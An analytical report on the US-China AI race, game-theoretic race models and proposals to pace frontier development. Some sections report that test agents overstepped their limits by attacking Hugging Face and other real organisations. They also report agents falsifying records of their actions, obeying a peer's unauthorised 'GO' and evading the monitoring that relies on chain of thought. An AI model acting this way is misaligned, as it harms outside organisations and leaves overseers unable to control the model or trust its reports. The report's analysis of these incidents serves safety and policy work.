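|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Emil Michael | May 2026 | China and the United States, overall | 6 to 12 months |
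| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |

The answer also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which immediately beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of web design code. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) took this as the end of the lead. CAISI estimated that Kimi K3 was still well behind in cyber operations, which matter more to an army. However, it based that estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than its other results.

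The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Leading models score around 1,500 there, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 times in 100. This shows how similar the models seem in ordinary conversation, but it is weak evidence of whether they can break into a guarded network.

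Outsiders cannot compare the models that each side keeps private, and forecasts also differ. The House committee chairmen see the American lead in cyber skills shrinking, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Officials have described the gap between American and Chinese AI in very different ways. In May Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, and in September Stanley insisted that the American technology sector would stay ahead. If they are right, the United States has some months it could use for safety work. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and concludes that democracies can slow down, but only by the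 length of their lead. He and the officials therefore disagree more about how to use a lead than about China.

### Copying a lead through distillation

One reason Chinese companies stay close is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model a very large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. The developer can do this with ordinary access to the teacher, without stealing its weights. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 Stanford demonstration in which researchers spent $600 making a model based on Meta's Llama much better at following instructions. Training Llama itself had cost $82,000.

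Distillation also has limits. The Stanford researchers saved money because someone else had already paid for the base model. A student model learns mainly what its training questions cover, and the developer still needs chips to train it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at exploiting software flaws than at other tasks.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. The House Homeland Security Committee says the companies used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions a frontier model learns from, but a model learns much more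 per token from a strong model's answers than from ordinary web pages. There is no public estimate of how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying.

Distillation weakens the case for speed, because a company that relies on copying a competitor's models will also slow down when the competitor does. It could use the time to catch up, but it would need its own discoveries to move ahead. If American companies speed up, they give it better models to copy. Michael has a good reply to part of this argument, which is that the copies often lack the original's safeguards, so the United States may face a dangerous model soon after it builds one, whoever is ahead.

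Elbaum wants the Pentagon to protect its lead by placing staff inside AI companies and getting exclusive access to important new capabilities before their public release. Exclusive access would help, because outsiders cannot distil a model until they can use it. Hegseth's 30-day rule starts at public release, when copying can also start. But Elbaum's proposal would also delay public access to the best models, which the companies would be unlikely to welcome.

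### From a better model to a stronger army

Elbaum says an army needs access to frontier models to gain a military advantage, but must also integrate, test and deploy them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* goes further and predicts that adoption will decide the military race. The Pentagon's record supports this, since a lead of four to nine months can disappear before a new model gets security approval.

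Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. The United States may well win on those terms, given its use of Maven in the war with Iran. But it could win while building new models more slowly, as long as it kept deploying the ones it has.

Winning the race also depends on industrial capacity. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's fear of Chinese AI-driven drones skips most of the steps: obtaining the minerals, making the parts, building the factories and moving the aircraft to the front. China is strong in manufacturing and leads in robots, while the United States has by some estimates more than ten times as many data centres. Pentagon leaders also stress production. Meink told industry leaders in February that a weapon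 too expensive to build in sufficient numbers is "a failed program", according to The Washington Times (2026). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wants to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million to $55 billion.

Cyber operations are the main exception, because the model carries out most of the operation and an attacker needs neither factories nor shipping. In AISI's hardest test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. If one side had the newer model and the other only the older, a lead of a few months could decide who gets into whose systems. Better models might also speed up weapons design, but an army would still have to build the weapons. The officials' argument is therefore strong for cyber operations and much weaker for a war over territory, where a few months' lead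 in AI would matter only after years of procurement.

### Whether a lost lead is gone for good

If Chinese companies can stay within several months of American ones, American companies could presumably do the same if they fell behind. The best Chinese models come with open weights, which makes them easier to study. This might change, since the House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Still, the United States would start with more computing power and far more private investment than China had when it began to catch up.

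A lost lead would be permanent only if the leader could use it to stop others from catching up. Recursive self-improvement is the most likely way this would happen. If a model a few months ahead can build its successor much faster than its rivals can build theirs, the gap in ability grows even if the gap in months stays the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key uncertainty, and warns that officials who fear falling behind could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

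For the officials to be right, AI must become powerful enough to make the winner unbeatable, yet still obey the winner. Bauschard finds the same tension in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will serve states obediently. Both could be true, because a government might solve the control problem just in time, but faster development leaves less time to solve it.

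Trump answers that the United States can add guardrails as it goes and that many of the feared events won't happen. The country already manages other dangerous technologies while using them. But engineers learned from aircraft and reactor accidents that each destroyed one machine or one site, and a loss of control over advanced AI may not allow a second attempt. For those who want a slower pace, the main question is how likely such a loss is and what the incidents of 2026 show about it.

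### A race in numbers

Two governments can understand these risks and race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each side can race or pause. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race or both pause, neither gains an advantage. In a catastrophe, each side loses C. The probability of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does, and zero if neither does.

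| What happens | Result for your side | C = 40 | C = 100 | C = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you race | 10 − 0.15C | 4 | −5 | −35 |
| Only your rival races | −10 − 0.15C | −16 | −25 | −55 |
| Both race | −0.20C | −8 | −20 | −60 |

If your rival pauses, you get 10 − 0.15C by racing and 0 by pausing, so racing is better when C is below about 67. If your rival races, you get −0.20C by racing and −10 − 0.15C by pausing, so racing is better when 0.05C is less than 10, or C is below 200.

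When C is below 67, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. At C = 40, both race and end up with −8, although both would have had 0 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say a pause is impossible usually have it in mind. When C is above 200, each side does better by pausing, even if the other keeps racing.

When C is between 67 and 200, the best choice depends on what the other side does. At C = 100, you prefer to pause if your rival pauses (0 against −5) and to race if it races (−20 against −25). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Stanley's objection to unilateral restraint is correct in this range, but both sides would gain from pausing if each could rely on the other to do the same.

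The same calculation gives the level of trust each government needs. If p is the probability that its rival will pause, pausing is the better bet when p is greater than 100/C − 0.5. A government would have to be at least 75% sure of its rival at C = 80, 50% sure at C = 100, and only 17% sure at C = 150. The more governments fear a catastrophe, the less evidence of each other's good faith they need to cooperate.

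The two governments also have to agree roughly about the danger. If one thinks the probabilities are only half as high, its limits double to about 133 and 400, so at C = 100 it will race whatever its rival does. The rival may believe the original figures, but it still has to race because −20 is better than −25, so in that case convincing only one side of the risk is not enough.

All these limits depend on the invented numbers, particularly on the assumption that a one-sided pause lowers the risk only from 20% to 15%. If a one-sided pause lowered the risk to 10%, both limits would be 100. Each side's best choice would then not depend on what the other side did, so trust would make no difference.

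### Racing to the Precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model as one in which every team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster.

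Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The second team will drop all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader can stay in front only by keeping its safety level at or below 0.3, so the winner has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the teams are only half as hostile, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, because its rival would rather lose to a fairly careful winner than win recklessly.

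In this model, a larger lead does improve safety, as the officials say, but only if the leader uses it to take more precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more teams and more hostility can increase the danger. To their surprise, so can more information, because teams that know they are close to their rivals take fewer precautions. Public rankings that show China a few months behind may therefore add to the pressure. Under an agreement, however, each side would need information to check that the other was complying.

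### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning, a possibility that Armstrong and his co-authors excluded. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly.

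The choice depends on how far ahead the frontrunner is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how much a catastrophe would cost compared with the value of a safe victory. There are four possible outcomes:

- *Safe Harmony*: a catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- *Trust*: both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will race.
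- *Preemption*: both race because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The paper's formulas give thresholds for two equal states that are fairly sure the technology is possible and believe that the winner takes everything. These states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they pause only if they trust each other, and above that both pause even without trust. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

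What leaders say about victory can therefore affect whether they can agree. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, points out that Trump and Bessent talk as though the winner's advantage were at its maximum, which leaves the least room for a pause. Guarantees to the loser would leave more room for one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the organisers of a strategy game about AI races came to consider agreements that protect each state's autonomy critical to a good outcome.

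Sinha also argues that export controls on chips cannot end Subversion, because the laggard stops only when it fears a catastrophe more. This is right about the laggard's motives, since in the model a state that is further behind needs a stronger fear before it will pause. But the controls also lower the laggard's chance of winning, and a frontrunner with a large lead can pause at much less risk. When the frontrunner is 0.2 ahead on the model's scale, a laggard that races alone raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When the lead is 0.5, its chance rises only from under 1% to about 3%.

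The model simplifies the decision by having the states choose once, all or nothing, and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% after looking at surveys of researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%. They concede that there is little room for a moratorium now but think it is growing. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign that governments take the danger more seriously, but Trump rescinded that order soon after he took office. Their model refutes the claim that a pause can never be in a state's interest, but it cannot show which of the four situations the United States and China are in.

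### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop a race without relying on trust. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to gain that dominance. They think the major powers are already more or less in this position.

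In the worked example, if sabotage cut a sole racer's gain from 10 to 2 and its rival's loss to 2, the limits would fall from 67 and 200 to about 13 and 40. At C = 100, both sides would then pause even without trusting each other. This assumes that sabotage is free and reliable, and critics doubt it would be either.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the proposal appeared. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A state using sabotage would have to act before the dangerous model exists, relying on intelligence about a training run that may look like any other. It would have to choose between risking a war over a harmless project and waiting for certainty until it may be too late. Developers can also spread their work over many sites and keep copies of the weights, so an attack might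 delay them by only a few months.

The threat could also push a frightened government to act early. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. Over the years they ran the strategy game, its organisers also grew much more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, neither side has much reason to race or to sabotage the other's data centres.

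## Why researchers and company heads want a slower pace

Whether racing makes sense depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, and some of the people most worried about a catastrophe build the models themselves. They point out that in 2026 AI has been doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and that models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests that nobody had told them to attack.

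### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, its research staff's coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. A November update estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

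These figures measure activity, and an hour of an agent's work isn't worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's staff ran more experiments per person in 2026, but the company also had more computing power. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to increasingly limit the pace.

Pretraining results are closer to a measure of progress. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the average prediction error, or loss, of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%. At roughly 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The company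 expects more surprises at around 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

OpenAI's perplexity figures show a steep acceleration in 2026, but slow progress in the years before makes the contrast look larger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity because OpenAI made most of its progress in later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

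The cause of the acceleration is also less certain than the acceleration itself. OpenAI credits most of its gains in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

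METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the acceleration with deep access to Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought research done by AI itself probably explained most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

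Good researchers also need judgement about which ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and they did worse than people. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. The test had only 92 pairs of proposals, and newer models may do better. But if the weakness is real, people will still have to choose which safety research to pursue, and that part of the work may not speed up as much as the rest.

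The main counterevidence comes from Google DeepMind, which in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its position has since become less clear. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from both companies to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while actual projects are messy. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason to doubt the shortest timelines, but it is compatible with research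 moving twice as fast. Current estimates of AI's effect on the pace of research range from no significant effect at Google to most of a doubling at Anthropic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by launching tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and was running with reduced safeguards.

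Some agents found a way to leave one another messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned jobs to many others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Many could already produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automatic grader would check how they got those answers. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

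OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. The following week, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

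OpenAI did not find the agents until an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

METR looked closely at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to attack an outside company until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part.

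About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The cases it found occurred in small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the grader rather than people. But investigators depend on the same records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated cases.

The agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident plan to gain power, so the episode is less like the takeover some researchers fear. It also required only a hard task, a strong tendency to keep trying and a chance to cooperate, without any malicious instruction or unusual goal.

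METR's access was good but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They could not run the main model themselves and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the huge transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR wrote that it knew of no important redactions other than those it noted.

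The investigators also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In September, three outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had in May attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Willison (2026) calls that attack "undisclosed". The May attack weakens the case for treating the July attack as a single accident.

OpenAI gives good reasons to think the attack was preventable. In a test it created after the incident, running a model with the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so a new kind of misbehaviour might be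 harder to catch.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the models had internet access.

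In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the early part of each run, since a model that believes it is in a simulation has reason to treat what it finds as part of the exercise. It is less convincing for the later part, because Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target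 was real, but Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AISI. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false belief about access cannot explain the incident.

Meta's case was apparently simpler. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular said the model had not escaped its test environment or done anything sophisticated, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta has not named the affected company or disclosed whether any data was exposed.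 Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring such tests in real time.

### Pachocki, Coxon and Christiano

On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most detailed technical case for slowing down. He argues in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Developers can reward good behaviour in the situations they think of, but more capable models work in less familiar ones, and no theory predicts how they will act there. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people while they broke into computers.

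Without such a theory, developers have to watch what models do. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text, so a model has no direct incentive to hide its reasoning. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling what they write and at solving problems without writing anything down.

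Behavioural tests are becoming less reliable too. A November entry in METR's *Notes* (2026) compared 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two apart, often because a situation looks fake. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment if the model knows it is being tested.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful, aligned models to defend computer systems against hostile models. He accepts this need but rejects "racing forward at all costs". Yet his own company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He therefore wants shared safety standards and international coordination as well as voluntary slowdowns.

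Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Coxon's criticism is harsher than Pachocki's because it covers the companies' conduct as well as the state of the science.

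Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, made the strongest forecast. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The events of July fit that description well, although the agents were trying to get a passing grade, not to gain wider control.

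### Reasons for doubt

None of the incidents is known to have hurt anyone. They happened in tests of hacking ability, where developers had told the models to break into something and switched off the usual safeguards. An AI takeover would require much more, including goals that last beyond a single task and the ability to overcome organised human resistance. The agents' activity at Hugging Face fell sharply once many of their runs ended.

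Forecasts of catastrophe also rest on judgement, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. "High risk" can mean 20% to one listener and 80% to another. Experts have erred in both directions on the easier question of how fast AI improves. Naam shows that some forecasts far exceeded what AI achieved in real work, while METR's staff had not expected the substantial acceleration they found at Anthropic. Forecasters could therefore be overestimating the danger or underestimating it.

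Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful. Investors can take a warning that a model may soon exceed human control as a sign that it is very capable, and strict rules might burden smaller competitors most. Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi reports.

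These are good reasons to distrust promises of restraint, but weaker reasons to doubt the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did, OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand transcripts to analyse, and Coxon gave up a job at a leading company. The incidents also did commercial damage. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that they had eroded trust in frontier models and made security more important when companies choose a supplier. OpenAI paused some of its training and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results.

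### What follows for armed forces

The incidents are more relevant to agents that can reach many systems and work with other agents, as in the Pentagon's Agent Network, than to a model that drafts travel forms for a clerk, which has few ways to act on its own. The network's agents are not supposed to select or strike targets by themselves. But OpenAI's agents were also instructed to stay within their tasks, at least according to their own reasoning, and hundreds went beyond them.

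The 30-day deployment rule leaves little time to discover such behaviour. OpenAI built the models and had full access to them, yet 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message on 12 May and the alert on 19 July. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the Pentagon's 30 days begin only after a company has tested and released a model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, also played a smaller part in the attack, so public release does not rule out this kind of failure.

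Military testers would need to check whether agents obey false orders, since one of OpenAI's agents accepted "GO" from a peer that had no authority to give it. They could insert a false order from another agent and count how many agents obey. They should also check whether a model can tell an exercise from a real operation. Armed forces often use the same software for both, and Claude attacked real companies while treating them as part of a simulation. Testing before deployment is not enough, because a model that detects the test could still behave differently in service.

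The Pentagon can reduce the risk before alignment is perfect. OpenAI's results suggest that the controls around a model can make a very large difference. A contract for "any lawful use" can keep the controls that hold an agent to its orders, as long as it separates them from a vendor's limits on military purposes. Someone must also watch the agents while they work and have the authority to stop them. The GAO's October review suggests that some Pentagon projects have not decided who that will be.

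## What the proposals for slowing would do, and whether they cover military AI

Nearly all the proposals for slowing AI target the companies that train frontier models, not the armed forces that use them. They differ in who must comply, what must slow down, how long the limit lasts and who checks compliance. These details determine how much a slowdown would affect the Pentagon.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

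In January 2026 Amodei still thought a slowdown was out of the question. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) quotes him blaming "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". Hassabis, who spoke on the same panel in Davos, wanted slower progress but said it would require coordination.

By June, Amodei wanted binding rules but not yet a slower pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a model that fails safety tests should not be released to the public. Anthropic published a framework for such a law on the same day. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either have more than $500 million in AI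 revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block their models or withdraw them from the market.

Over the summer, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the letter did not specify how pacing would work.

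Amodei tried to fill that gap in his essay of 12 September. The attack on Hugging Face and the growing role of AI in AI research had convinced him that safety work could no longer keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps.

The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would get desks, badges and company laptops. Without this step, no company could be sure that its rivals were keeping a promise to slow down, though the step would not slow development by itself. Anthropic committed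 to it without waiting for the others.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. This step needs help from governments because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes this help as an antitrust waiver.

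The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei sets out four levels of agreement, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. A ban on AI assistance for biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. A full pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

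The first level is the only one that names a weapon, and it would restrict armed forces little because most states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. The third could affect them much more, because a treaty on self-improvement could bind military laboratories that use AI to build AI, which an agreement among companies could not. Such a treaty would be hard to enforce, since satellites cannot detect how quickly a model is improving.

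Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports and to act against smuggling, theft of models and unauthorised distillation. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. This timetable does not fit well with his warning that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, a treaty would probably come too late, and the first two steps would have to provide most of the protection.

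Beijing objected to the export controls. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against confrontation and "vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he outlines a federal law for frontier developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the main provisions:

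- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it finds unsafe.
- Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
- A new model has to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before its developer may use it to build a more powerful one.
- Companies must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

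According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

The waiting period is the most concrete limit on the pace of development that the head of a frontier company has proposed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work.

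Suppose, as an illustration, that building the next model would take a company 120 days with its current tools, and a newly trained model would speed up the work. During the wait, staff would continue with the current tools. Afterward, the new model would do the rest faster.

| Waiting period | Time to the next model if the new one doubles the speed | If it makes the work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
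| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

The wait makes little difference when AI speeds up research only moderately, but a large one when the speed-up is extreme, because it would prevent a developer from finishing successive generations within a few weeks of each other. Every figure in the table is still below 120 days, so progress would be faster than with today's tools. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI made this criticism, saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

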